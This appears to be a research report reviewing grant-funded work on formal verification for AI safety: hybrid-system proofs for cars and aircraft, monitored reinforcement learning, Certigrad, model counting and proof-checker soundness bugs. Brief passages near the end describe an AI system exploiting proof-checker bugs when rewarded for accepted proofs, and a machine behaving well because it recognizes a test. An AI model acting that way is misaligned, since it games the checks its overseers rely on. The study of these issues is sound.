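The question mark denotes a test, here of the distance condition, and ∪ denotes a free choice between two options. The part in braces describes the motion. Position p changes at rate v and speed v changes at rate a, as long as the car isn't moving backward and the clock t has not passed T. An asterisk after a program means it repeats any number of times. If α is the repeated program and φ is "the car is still short of the truck", the formula [α]φ means that φ holds after every possible run of α. The safety theorem is that [α]φ is true whenever the car starts with enough room to stop.

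Because of the free choice, the program specifies only when the car may accelerate, not when it should. The theorem therefore covers every controller that obeys the rule, including one that brakes far too often.

KeYmaera X, the successor to Platzer's KeYmaera, is a program for building and checking proofs in this logic. No algorithm can prove or disprove every formula in it, so people have to help, mostly by finding invariants and simplifying the arithmetic.

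### Why the aircraft proof took so much work

ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was developing for large aircraft, advises pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. It is meant to keep aircraft from coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It chooses its advice using a large table of precomputed scores.

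In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) considered the table too complex to verify directly because it defines more than 29 million regions. Instead, they worked out where the other aircraft can be without risk of a near collision if the pilot follows a given piece of advice. They proved these "safe regions" correct in KeYmaera and compared them with the table. The FAA sponsored the research, and the NSF supported the underlying tool.

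They checked 4,461,600 head-on encounters. In 44,306 of them, about 1 percent, the advice did not meet the safety condition. (The paper gives 1.2 percent, which doesn't match its counts.) No advice could have prevented a near collision in 11,524 of these cases, but different advice would have been safe in the other 32,782.

In one example, the other aircraft is 4,000 feet away, 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500 feet per minute, while the pilot is climbing at 1,980. They will meet in 20 seconds. If the pilot keeps climbing, the aircraft pass 560 feet apart. ACAS X advises the pilot not to climb. If the pilot complies, leveling off at the rate the paper assumes, the aircraft climbs only about another 68 feet and passes 32 feet below the other one.

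The comparison covered only ACAS X's first piece of advice, which the system might correct later, and assumed that the pilot reacts immediately. The ACAS X team had also found some of the same problems through simulation.

The proof was laborious partly because it needed two descriptions of each safe region. The simpler one requires the aircraft to be far enough apart at every future moment. It is convenient for proofs, but nobody can check infinitely many moments for each entry in the table. The second description instead uses separate inequalities for different parts of the flight path, and the team had to prove that the two descriptions are equivalent.

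Software can in principle derive the second from the first by quantifier elimination, which removes phrases such as "for every t" from statements about real numbers, but in practice this takes far too long. According to *The KeYmaera X Proof IDE* (2017), the running time of practical solvers is doubly exponential in the number of variables. The doubly exponential function 2^(2^n), for example, is 256 for n = 3 and more than 4 billion for n = 5. The extended ACAS X proof had 18 variables, and most of the effort went into simplifying the arithmetic.

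### Tactics and proof terms

Platzer's FLI project set out to reduce this work with tactics, small programs that carry out many proof steps at once. Revathi Kumar's *AI Researcher Andre Platzer* (2016) reports that the team added tactics for "contextual equivalence", which replace part of a formula with an equivalent part without taking the rest apart. For example, once a user has proved the two descriptions of a safe region equivalent, such a tactic can substitute one for the other inside the safety theorem, so the user doesn't have to prove the whole theorem again.

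*Bellerophon* (Fulton, Mitsch and colleagues, 2017) describes the language for writing tactics and demonstrates it on a skydiver who must open a parachute early enough to land at a safe speed. One step of the proof derives a > d from a ≥ b ≥ c > d, where some of the letters stand for longer expressions. A person sees at once that this follows, but the arithmetic solver needed at least 15 minutes on a 32-core machine. The remedy is to prove the fact for any four numbers and then apply it to the expressions.

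The proof is harder once the parachute is open. The skydiver's velocity v is negative and approaches a limit, −c, and Fulton and colleagues have to prove that it never reaches that limit. They add a quantity y that exists only in the proof and changes so that y²(v + c) always equals 1. Then v + c can never be zero, because the product would be zero too. Bellerophon's library can often construct such quantities automatically.

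KeYmaera X checks every step of an automated proof with a core of about 1,700 lines of code, so a faulty tactic may fail to find a proof but can't get a wrong step accepted. The main exception is arithmetic, for which KeYmaera X normally relies on outside solvers.

In an interview for FLI, Creighton's *How to Create AI That Can Safely Navigate Our World* (2018), Platzer said that the correctness of the old KeYmaera's results had depended on some 66,000 lines of code. The new design is a big improvement, but FLI can't take much credit for it, because the team had already presented it in *KeYmaera X* (Fulton, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015) on 9 August 2015, before FLI's projects began.

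The grant also supported a logic of proof terms. A proof term is a complete record of a proof, which a separate program can check without relying on the program that found it. As Kumar describes the plan, proof terms would also provide a foundation for turning verified models into working code, and a permanent explanation of why people believe a system is safe.

The most tangible product was the first public release of KeYmaera X's source code, which included the new tactics. The team improved later releases after watching students use the program in Platzer's course. But nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much effort the tactics saved. The team tried them on parts of the ACAS X proof, but neither Kumar's profile nor the Bellerophon paper reports how long the work took with and without them. A fair comparison would have been difficult, because the work mainly took people's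 time and a proof is much easier to do the second time.

KeYmaera X and Bellerophon were still in use in 2023. Mitsch's *ARCH-COMP23 Hybrid Systems Theorem Proving*, a report on that year's competition between provers, includes a simple car model with both a fully automatic KeYmaera X proof and a script in an extended version of Bellerophon.

### Letting a learning system choose

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives rewards and learns which actions earn the most reward. This is dangerous in a real car, because the agent may have to crash many times before it learns to avoid crashing. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, used the free choice in hybrid programs to avoid this. The agent learns which action is best among those the proof has shown to be safe.

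Their method uses two monitors, which KeYmaera X derives from the verified model along with a proof that they are correct. The controller monitor checks whether the model allows an action. At 11 meters from the truck, for example, it would allow the car to brake but not to accelerate. The model monitor checks whether the last movement matched the model's equations. If the car accelerated for 0.1 seconds, it should have traveled 1.01 meters and reached 10.2 m/s. At each step, the software does the following:

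1. Run the model monitor on the last movement.
2. If the movement matched the model, let the agent choose among the actions that the controller monitor allows.
3. If it didn't match, let the agent choose any action.
4. Carry out the action, observe the result and update what the agent has learned.

Fulton and Platzer proved that if the model is accurate, the agent never enters an unsafe state, even during training. The proof works for any reinforcement learning algorithm because it doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions.

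Step 3 is debatable. It assumes that once the model is wrong, the model's list of safe actions is no longer reliable. But when a car detects that its model is slightly wrong, braking is usually still better than trying something at random.

They tested the method on a simulated cruise control that should follow another car without hitting it or losing it. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned controller from 12,848 starting states, leaving out those in which even full braking would not prevent a crash.

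| Result | With monitors | Without monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 0 | 10,492 |
| Lost the car ahead | 12,375 | 2,284 |
| Followed steadily | 473 | 72 |

The monitors prevented every crash, as the theorem implies they should. But the resulting cruise control was nearly useless, because it lost the car ahead from 96 percent of the starting states. Fulton and Platzer write that the monitored agent fell behind less often than the unmonitored one, but their figures show that it fell behind more than five times as often. The unmonitored agent is also a weak baseline because it had learned very little. It crashed from 82 percent of the starting states, hardly better than after 1,000 steps.

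In 5 percent of steps in a second experiment, the simulator moved the cars two units closer together than the model predicted. After the same amount of training, the monitored agent crashed from 5 starting states and the other agent from 10,561. A third version rewarded the agent for returning to situations the model describes. Crashes fell from 41 to 34 when the disturbance occurred half the time, and from 3 to 2 when it occurred 5 percent of the time. These differences are too small to support a firm conclusion.

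The paper's acknowledgments list the FLI grant and two NSF grants. One of the NSF grants had already funded the technology behind the 2015 aircraft proof, so the government was paying for closely related work before FLI did. The Bellerophon paper credits the same three grants and the US Air Force's research office, and the 2018 survey credits DARPA and FLI. The results of FLI's funding therefore can't be separated from those of the government's.

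### A proof about the wrong road

The main objection to this approach is that the proof is about a model, which may not match real road conditions. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s² instead of 5. The truck is 11.5 meters away, and the controller monitor allows the car to accelerate because this is more than the 11.414 meters it requires. A tenth of a second later, the car is moving at 10.2 m/s with 10.49 meters left, but it now needs 17.34 meters to stop, so it hits the truck at about 6.4 m/s.

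The model monitor doesn't help here. The car accelerated exactly as the model predicted, so the monitor detects nothing wrong until the car brakes, and by then no action can prevent the crash.

Fulton and Platzer accept that the guarantee depends on the model, but they argue that an explicit model at least makes it possible to detect when reality differs from it. They suggest using several models at once. The software discards any model that conflicts with observations and allows only actions that are safe under all the rest. If the models in the example include both a dry and a wet road, the car may not accelerate unless the truck is at least 18.35 meters away. While it still has plenty of room, the car could also brake briefly to test which model is right.

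This protects the car as long as one of the models is accurate, but on ice neither would be. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Fulton and colleagues extended the idea with rules that change a model and its proof together. Designers then don't have to write every model in advance, though they still have to anticipate the kinds of change that might occur. Adding models also has a drawback, because each one can rule out more actions.

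The aircraft proofs have become more realistic too. Jeannin and colleagues had assumed that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed. *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) treats the encounter as a game between two pilots who make independent decisions. It uses KeYmaera X to prove that, under stated conditions, one pilot can avoid a near collision whatever the other does. The proofs still depend on a limit on how sharply the other aircraft can maneuver, because a pilot can't reliably avoid a much more agile aircraft. The Air Force's research office funded this work.

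### Obstacles beyond the controller

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) starts from what any verifier needs, which is a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to prove. It then identifies five obstacles to verifying AI systems.

The first difficulty is modeling the environment. In rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables. The usual solution is to allow for everything that might happen, but a model in which other drivers can do anything will produce constant false alarms. The second is writing the specification, since nobody has a mathematical definition of a pedestrian to check an image-recognition network against. The third is that learning systems are hard to model and may change as new data arrive.

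The fourth obstacle is computing power. Verification software has to handle far larger systems than before, and it has to answer questions of degree as well as check yes-or-no properties. The last obstacle is designing systems to be correct from the start, which requires a theory of how to combine learned and conventional parts.

Platzer's approach largely avoids the third obstacle, because the monitors restrict the agent's actions without analyzing how it learns. The approach also fits Seshia and colleagues' advice to specify what the whole vehicle must do, such as keeping a minimum distance from every object, rather than what each learned part must do. They also recommend identifying the assumptions a system relies on and checking them during use, much as the model monitor does.

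Perception is a bigger gap, because the braking rule can't help if the car's camera misses the truck. In their survey, Fulton and Platzer call the formal specification of perception an open problem.

### From monitors to verified networks

Other researchers worked on learning under formal constraints. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists Fulton and Platzer's method as one of about ten methods for pursuing rewards while keeping exploration safe.

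An alternative to having a monitor correct a network's decisions while it runs is to prove beforehand that they never need correcting. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer did this in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) by turning the rule for safe actions into a condition on the network. For the car, the condition would be that the network always brakes when the truck is too close for the car to accelerate safely. A neural network verifier checks the condition for all relevant inputs, and the proof in differential dynamic logic extends the result to journeys of any length.

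Braking distance depends on the square of the speed, but efficient neural network verifiers handle only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues wrote software that splits problems with nonlinear conditions into linear pieces without losing accuracy. They used it to prove aircraft collision-avoidance networks safe in two scenarios and to find the regions where networks fail in other scenarios.

Those proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact. In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (2025), Teuber, Lohar and Beckert allowed for limited errors in sensing, calculation and control, so a proof can cover a car whose distance sensor is slightly inaccurate. They then generated versions of the networks whose rounding errors stay within the allowed limit.

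## Proving that learning and reasoning software is correct

Platzer's monitors restrict a learning system's actions, but they don't check whether its learning software works as designed. Researchers on four other projects sought guarantees about the software's computation. Alex Aiken and Stefano Ermon at Stanford worked on software that reasons with probabilities. Ramana Kumar at Cambridge and Bas Steunebrink at the Swiss lab IDSIA were interested in machines that would one day rewrite themselves, and they disagreed about whether proofs could keep such machines safe.

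### Bugs that look like noise

Aiken planned to write four standard algorithms for calculating probabilities and prove each one correct. According to the abstract published by the Future of Life Institute, "correct" means something different for each algorithm. For example, the junction tree algorithm should give exact answers, while Gibbs sampling draws random samples and only has to approach the right answer as the number of samples grows.

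The research instead produced Certigrad, a system for training neural networks, described in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017). The researchers wrote Certigrad in Lean, then a new proof assistant, and used Lean to prove that it calculates gradients correctly. A gradient shows how a network's loss changes with each of its weights, and training adjusts the weights accordingly.

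Mistakes in gradients are hard to notice. Suppose a network uses the softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), and a programmer enters its slope as 1/(1 + eˣ). The correct slope is eˣ/(1 + eˣ). At x = 3 the program returns 0.05 instead of 0.95, but both numbers are positive, so training may still push the weights in roughly the right direction and the network just learns badly. Selsam and colleagues mention a bug report about Theano, a popular machine learning library, in which one model's loss kept growing during training. After various experiments, the developers decided that Theano probably had a bug, but nobody had found it when the paper came out.

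In Lean, the programmer would state that the function equals the slope of softplus for every x and then try to prove it. Lean works out the true slope and reduces the claim to

1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)

This is false for every x except 0, so the proof fails. It also contains the correct formula, on the right-hand side.

### What Certigrad proves

Many networks use random numbers during training, which makes bugs even harder to spot. Suppose z is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the loss is (θ + z)². The average loss is θ² + 1, so its slope at θ = 3 is 6. A correct program that draws one z at a time returns 8 or 4, which average 6. If a faulty program returned 8 or 2, the average would be 5, but a developer who saw only the individual results would have trouble telling the error from ordinary randomness.

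Certigrad's main theorem rules out such errors for any network that a user builds from its parts:

average of the sampled gradients = gradient of the average loss

The theorem holds only under certain conditions, such as that the averages exist and that certain functions in the network are differentiable. Selsam and colleagues discovered some of these conditions only when they got stuck on a proof. They wrote a tactic that checks the conditions for a particular network, and used it on a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress images and reconstruct them.

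They used the proof to guide the programming. The first version of the gradient function returned zero, and they worked out what it should return instead from each failed step of the proof. They then wrote a faster version that stores intermediate results. The code was short and simple, but they made two mistakes in it and found both through the proof.

The autoencoder took only 7 percent longer per pass through the data than the same model in TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software, and its loss fell at the same rate. Lean checks the proof once, during development, so the proof doesn't slow down training. Most of the running time goes into multiplying matrices, for which Certigrad uses a fast conventional library called Eigen. The test used a small model of handwritten digits on two processor cores, although most deep learning already ran on graphics chips.

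The guarantee has several gaps:

- Nobody proved that Eigen multiplies matrices correctly.
- The theorem is about exact real numbers, which a computer rounds.
- Selsam and colleagues assumed many standard facts of mathematics as axioms instead of proving them.

The last gap is the most dangerous, because one false axiom can make everything provable. For example, the rule x/x = 1 needs the condition that x ≠ 0. Without it, 0 = 0 × 1 = 0 × (0/0) = (0 × 0)/0 = 0/0 = 1. The team's first axioms left out some conditions of this kind. The team later added them and repaired the proofs without having to change the program.

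A correct gradient also doesn't guarantee successful training, because sampled gradients can be right on average and still vary so much that the network learns almost nothing. But the theorem rules out one large class of explanations when something goes wrong. Selsam and colleagues wrote that the method added a lot of work overall but made programming less mentally demanding, because Lean kept track of how the parts fitted together.

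### Who paid for Certigrad

Aiken's $100,813 grant almost certainly funded the paper, although he was not an author. The acknowledgments list "Future of Life Institute grant 2016-158712" as the only funding but don't name the grant's principal investigator. Liang, one of the three co-authors, also had an FLI grant, but Selsam (2019), in his doctoral thesis *Neural Networks and the Satisfiability Problem*, thanks FLI for a research grant and Aiken for help with the application.

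The same grant, with 2017 instead of 2016 in its number, supported *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (2018). In this paper, a neural network called NeuroSAT learned to solve satisfiability (SAT) problems, which involve making each variable in a set true or false so that a list of conditions holds. Its training examples were labeled only "solvable" or "unsolvable". It solved more than 70 percent of the solvable test problems with 40 variables, and 85 percent of 4,888 problems about graphs, a kind it had not seen in training.

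This was a surprising result about what neural networks can learn, but it had little to do with the proposal. NeuroSAT comes with no guarantee, and when a problem has no solution it searches forever. The paper calls it "vastly less reliable" than conventional SAT solvers. Neither paper delivered any of the four algorithms in Aiken's abstract. A funder could see this as drift from the proposal or as a sensible use of a small grant by a talented student.

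### Counting with coin flips

In *Robust probabilistic inference engines for autonomous agents*, a set of slides for FLI, Ermon proposed applying techniques from logic and optimization to probability because these techniques can supply proofs of their answers. Conventional SAT solvers were one of the project's main tools.

Calculating a probability often means counting. Suppose a self-driving car describes a street with 100 yes-or-no variables, such as whether a pedestrian is looking at the road. If the situations that fit its observations are equally likely, the probability that the pedestrian will cross is the share of those situations in which the pedestrian crosses. Weighted counts handle situations that are not equally likely. But 100 variables allow about 10³⁰ combinations, far too many to list.

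A SAT solver can't count a formula's solutions directly, but it can often tell whether at least one exists. Random parity constraints turn this yes-or-no answer into an estimate of the count. For each constraint, a coin flip decides whether to include each variable, and one more flip decides whether the number of included variables that are true must be even or odd. Each solution has a 50 percent chance of meeting the constraint, so each constraint halves the number of solutions on average. If there are 1,024 solutions, ten constraints leave about one, since 1,024/2¹⁰ = 1.

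The average alone isn't enough, because a constraint might keep all the solutions half the time and remove all of them the other half. These constraints avoid that problem. Whether one solution survives says nothing about whether any other particular solution does, so the number left tends to stay fairly close to the average. For 1,024 solutions, standard inequalities give these limits:

| Constraints | Solutions left on average | Chance that any are left |
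|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | at least 89% |
| 10 | 1 | at least 50% |
| 13 | 0.125 | at most 12.5% |

The algorithm adds constraints in stages, trying several random sets at each stage, and stops when the solver usually finds no solution. If this happens after about ten constraints, the original problem probably has around 2¹⁰ solutions.

*Closing the Gap Between Short and Long XORs for Model Counting* (Zhao, Chaturapruek and colleagues, 2015) reports that the estimated number of solutions is within a factor of 16 of the true number, with whatever probability the user chooses. A higher probability requires more repetitions. If there are 1,024 solutions, the guarantee allows any estimate from 64 to 16,384.

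That guarantee is too crude for a car. In the Future of Life Institute's *How Self-Driving Cars Use Probability*, Ermon says that estimating a 0.01 chance that a car will cut in, when the real chance is 0.1, could lead to a fatal decision. The guarantee permits this tenfold error. A standard remedy is to count solutions to several independent copies of the problem at once. Four copies of a problem with 1,024 solutions have 1,024⁴ solutions, and taking the fourth root reduces a factor-of-16 error in the combined count to a factor of 2 in the original. But the solver then has to handle four times as many variables.

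### When the constraints are too long

The solver is the bottleneck. With 100 variables, a random parity constraint contains about 50 of them, and the solver can't deduce any of their values from it until it has chosen values for all but one. A constraint on two variables is much more useful, because choosing one value fixes the other. Parity constraints by themselves are easy to solve with the elimination method students learn for linear equations, but combining many long ones with the original conditions can make the search impractically slow.

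Shorter constraints are easier for the solver but can give a misleading count. Suppose a problem has 1,000 variables and 1,024 solutions, which differ only in ten of the variables. If a constraint includes each variable with a probability of 1 percent, it includes none of those ten about 90 percent of the time. Then either all the solutions meet the constraint or none do. On average, half the solutions still remain, but a single test provides very little information about the count.

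Zhao and colleagues worked out how long the constraints must be. When the number of constraints is proportional to the number of variables n, which is usually the hardest case for solvers, a length proportional to log n is necessary and sufficient for large n. Doubling n then adds only a fixed amount to the length of each constraint. When there are few constraints, each may need to contain a much larger share of the variables.

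Some problems remain too hard even with constraints of the minimum length. For those, the team proved limits that hold for constraints of any length. One is

number of solutions ≥ 2ᵐ × (chance that any are left after m constraints)

If solutions remain half the time after 20 constraints, there must be at least 2¹⁹, or about 524,000, solutions. In practice the solver estimates this chance by repeated trials, so the lower limit holds with high probability. With very short constraints the limit may be far below the true count, but a correct low limit can still help show that a danger is not negligible.

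The FLI article lists this paper among four from 2016 that came out of the project. Another showed how to draw exact random samples with optimization software, and the other two extended the use of random constraints and projections in inference. The grant supported an existing line of research. Ermon's group had already shown in 2014 that long constraints were not always necessary, and the paper by Zhao and colleagues appeared only three months after FLI's projects began. For the second year, the team planned to extend its guarantees from probabilities to the decisions based on them.

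Other groups worked on the same problem. Achlioptas and Theodoropoulos (2017), in *Probabilistic Model Counting with Short XORs*, traced the basic idea to an earlier result by Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani. They used a connection with the codes that correct errors in digital messages to show that much shorter constraints can still give rigorous guarantees, especially when there are many solutions. Ermon did not expect a complete solution. He told FLI that most computer scientists think no algorithm can reason well about every possible model.

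### Why a machine can't vouch for its successor

Kumar's project dealt with machines that replace themselves. The difficulty comes from a theorem Martin Löb proved in 1955. Suppose a robot, A, takes an action only after proving it safe in a formal system T, and is considering whether to hand over to a more capable robot, B.

1. B will follow the same rule, so it will take an action only if T proves the action safe.
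2. A can't predict what B will do, because B is more capable. It needs a general argument that covers all of B's actions.
3. The obvious argument uses the principle "if T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe".
4. Löb's theorem says that if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T also proves P itself.
5. So if A could prove the principle in T for every action, T would prove every action safe, including driving into a truck.

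A can still check any single proof B shows it. But A can't approve all of B's future proofs in advance, which it would have to do before giving up control.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case. If P is "0 = 1", the principle becomes the statement that T never proves 0 = 1, which means that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1.

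People who use T usually believe the principle anyway, and A could do the same by adding it to T as a new axiom. In this stronger system, A can approve a B that reasons in T. But B is weaker than A and can't approve a successor as strong as itself. If A starts with ten such axioms stacked on top of each other, it can approve a chain of ten replacements, each with one fewer axiom than the last, even though the machines are supposed to be improving.

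### Reasoning about HOL inside HOL

The proposal, archived by the Future of Life Institute, said that researchers had found partial solutions, but only on paper. Existing software for formal reasoning made them hard to implement. Kumar was well placed to try, because he had studied how to prove a proof assistant correct. HOL, short for higher-order logic, is the logic behind several proof assistants. Kumar and his colleagues had defined exactly what its statements mean, proved that its rules never lead from true statements to false ones, and produced a verified implementation. *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading* (2020) cites this work.

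In August 2015, just before FLI's projects began, Kumar and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute presented a version of the missing principle for HOL4, one of these proof assistants. They assumed that a certain enormous set exists, an assumption HOL can't prove. This let them build a model of HOL inside HOL. Everything HOL proves is true in the model, so for any statement P that means the same inside and outside the model, they could conclude "if HOL proves P, then P".

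This doesn't contradict Löb's theorem, because the principle depends on the extra assumption and covers only proofs that don't use it. It is a working version of robot A's stronger system. Kumar and Fallenstein also described how an infinite series of such assumptions could support systems that replace themselves repeatedly.

The result shows that a real proof assistant can handle this kind of reasoning, but it came too early to count as a product of the grant. It was only one part of the toy agents Kumar had promised FLI, which would also have to find proofs and act on them. His grant of $36,750 was the smallest of the ten, and a complete agent would have been a lot to expect from it.

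### Testing changes by experience

Steunebrink thought this approach was a mistake. In his abstract, he makes three objections to proofs about self-improving machines. The proofs rest on idealized assumptions about the world and about the rules people want to impose. Löb's theorem makes each machine trust its successors less. And even if a machine could check a proposed improvement, finding one that it can prove beneficial would take either extraordinary foresight or an impossibly long search.

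Steunebrink proposed to study machines that try small, reversible changes to themselves without first proving anything, and gradually come to rely on the changes that experience supports. The designers would control such a machine's growth much as a teacher does, by choosing its experiences and testing whether it still kept to its rules under pressure. *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, a 2016 paper he wrote with two colleagues, set out the approach and began to develop a theory of how to test what such a machine has understood.

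The objection about assumptions is strong. Platzer's car crashes on a wet road despite its proof, whereas a machine that learns from experience might discover the problem on the first rainy day, perhaps at low speed. But experience is a poor way to discover rare disasters. If a change causes a crash once in 10,000 trips, a machine that tries it on 1,000 trips has about a 90 percent chance of missing the problem. If it does crash, undoing the change won't reverse the damage. A capable machine might also behave well in a test because it recognizes that it is being tested.

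A proof like Kumar's can cover a one-in-10,000 event that no test included, but only if someone put that event into the model. Proofs therefore work best where designers can describe a program's environment precisely, as with software that runs on other software, and testing is more useful where they can't.

The way companies develop AI today is closer to Steunebrink's view. They train a new model, test it, release it gradually and withdraw it if something goes wrong, and nobody proves that it is safer than the last one. But engineers can't examine and reverse each change separately the way Steunebrink wanted, because training changes billions of weights at once.

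### Thirteen million lines of proof

Formal proof has advanced much faster than reasoning about self-replacing machines. Lean spread mainly because mathematicians built a large shared library for it and AI companies began training models to write proofs in it, and FLI's grants had little to do with either development.

By September 2026, Anthropic had announced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The company's Claude models wrote the proof, which has 13 million lines, according to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). Reading it at one line per second would take about 3,600 hours, but Lean checks every step, so people only have to make sure that the final theorem is stated correctly and that the checker works.

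Trail of Bits, a security company, showed how the second part can fail by producing a "proof" of the same theorem in a few lines. It used a mismatch in one of Lean's functions for handling text. When a program asked for a one-byte piece of text at an extremely large position, the function's mathematical definition returned an empty text, but the compiled version returned the entire original. Lean could therefore prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction. Certigrad had the same kind of gap, because its proofs covered one version of the matrix operations but the program ran Eigen's version.

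A careful user would have caught the trick, because Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and this list included an extra axiom that assumes the compiler is correct. Lean's developers merged the first part of the fix about three hours after the report and completed it five days later.

Ramana Kumar had found a more serious bug that July in the kernel, the small part of Lean that makes the final check on every proof. On 25 July he published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, according to the Lean developers' account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Kumar's disproof was false, but the kernel accepted it.

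The kernel didn't fully check certain data types that refer to themselves (Lean, 2026), so a malicious program could make it accept any theorem. The developers released a fix on 28 July. An independent checker called nanoda had a different bug, and Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both. Using two checkers therefore helps, but someone who studies both may still be able to fool them.

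An ordinary proof is very unlikely to trigger either bug by accident. The risk is greater when an AI system writes the proofs and its training rewards any proof the checker accepts, because the system may learn to exploit bugs. AI tools helped people find both bugs.

One response is to verify the checker. Kumar helped develop Candle, a verified proof checker, and his company now uses it, according to a comment in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*. Gödel's theorem still applies, so a proof that a checker's logic is consistent has to assume something the logic can't prove. But people can study a short list of assumptions much more thoroughly than thousands of lines of code.

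### Code that comes with a proof

Like Certigrad, *TorchLean* (2026) applies Lean to machine learning software, but on a larger scale. Users write neural networks in Lean much as they would in PyTorch, the most widely used deep learning library, and TorchLean converts each network into a graph of operations with an exact mathematical meaning. It can then check results from other verification programs against that graph.

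This matters for certificates of robustness like those described earlier. An image network has to fill in the area beyond the edge of a picture, and different programs may use different methods. If the verification program fills it with zeros but the network in use repeats the nearest pixels, the certificate may be valid for a slightly different network from the one in use.

AI systems now also write ordinary programs together with proofs that they are correct. Tegmark (2025) calls this "vericoding" in *Provably Safe AI*, a November talk. A person writes a formal specification, an AI system writes the program and the proof, and a simple checker verifies the proof. The success rate was 82 percent in Dafny, 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean. Dafny does much of the proving automatically, which probably explains part of the difference. On the easier task of proving that an existing program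 meets its specification, success rose from 68 to 96 percent in a year. These figures are from 2025, and AI systems have improved a lot since then.

Tegmark wants to go further and avoid putting the most powerful neural networks in control of anything. People would use the networks to discover algorithms and write them as verified programs, then run only the programs. He expects this to get easier as networks become more capable. It would work well for software with a clear specification, such as the Signal messaging app, which his team was verifying. It is much harder to see how it would work for a task like recognizing a pedestrian, which nobody can specify exactly.

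Even a simple specification can be wrong. Suppose a person asks for a program that sorts a list but specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI system could easily prove that it does. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. This is the same validity problem as in the robot vacuum cleaner example, and it matters more when a person reads only the specification and not the program.

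### Britain's Safeguarded AI program

Safeguarded AI, a program of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), may be the largest of these efforts to combine AI and proof for safety. Dalrymple (2023) made the original case for it in *Mathematics for Safe AI*. He argued that testing can't certify very powerful AI systems, because they may find and exploit situations that no one has thought of. He proposed building mathematical models of the relevant parts of the world and proving that an AI system's actions are safe in them. At the time, fewer than 0.4 percent of papers at the top AI conferences mentioned terms related to mathematical proof or similar methods.

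The program began in mid-2024 and was meant to show that such proofs could guard AI systems in areas where mistakes have serious consequences. ARIA hoped this would help persuade people to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks what it does. Ammann, who now directs the program, describes in *Safeguarded AI* how the plan had changed by May 2026. AI had improved faster than ARIA expected, so the program canceled its work on training special models and moved the £18 million for it into tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann also thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The program now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

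This goal is narrower but more realistic, because formal verification has already worked in security. In DARPA's HACMS program, which the 2015 research agenda also cited, verified software including the seL4 operating system core withstood sustained attacks by security experts, even on a helicopter that carries people. The obstacle has always been the amount of work, which grows quickly with the size of a system, and Ammann is betting that AI can now do most of that work.

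As AI takes over the proofs, people will have to concentrate on the specifications and assumptions. ARIA is therefore also paying for tools that help people find hidden assumptions and cases that a specification missed. Some would monitor a system in use and check whether what happens still fits the mathematical model. This partly answers Steunebrink's objection, because people could then learn from experience that an assumption was wrong, though perhaps too late, as with the car on the wet road. The program is due to end in late 2027.

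## How to tell whether the grants left anything behind

The ten projects produced theorems, software and benchmarks, but it is much harder to say what would be missing without FLI's funding. Six kinds of evidence help, from weakest to strongest: counts of papers and events, acknowledgements in papers, follow-on funding, people trained, changes in other funders' calls for proposals, and comparisons with what would have happened anyway.

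### Counting papers and workshops

A year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy reported FLI's early count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops. Both figures cover all 37 projects, an average of 1.2 papers and 2.4 workshops per project.

The workshop figure is the less reliable of the two because it includes events that grantees only took part in. Kumar's profile of Liang's project lists three events, and Liang only gave an invited talk at one of them. Liang and Dietterich both helped organize another, so a tally based on grantees' reports could easily count it twice.

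The paper count came too early to include Koh and Liang's influence functions, the certificates against altered images, outlier exposure or the benchmark of corrupted images. A count can also include research that started before the grant, and it gives a minor workshop paper the same weight as a result that thousands of people use.

### Open Philanthropy's review

In its 2017 review, Open Philanthropy considered four projects particularly likely to help the field grow and identified nine others that it might have funded itself. Together, these 13 projects make up about a third of the round.

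The review also covered the eight or so projects that were below the funding bar until Open Philanthropy added its money. Six had gone fairly well, and two had made less progress than expected.

These results are encouraging, but the evidence for them is thin. Dewey, who had moved to Open Philanthropy by then, was partly judging a competition he had helped to run, and FLI's staff read the review before it came out. The verdicts on the eight came from first-year reports, which the grantees wrote knowing their next payment depended on them. Open Philanthropy said it had not evaluated the projects in depth and had fairly low confidence in its ratings. It also gave no success rate for the projects above the bar, so we can't tell from six out of eight whether the panel's ranking predicted anything.

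The low budgets surprised Open Philanthropy. If about $60,000 a year doesn't pay for even one graduate student, someone else is paying for much of the research and deserves part of the credit.

### Reading the acknowledgements

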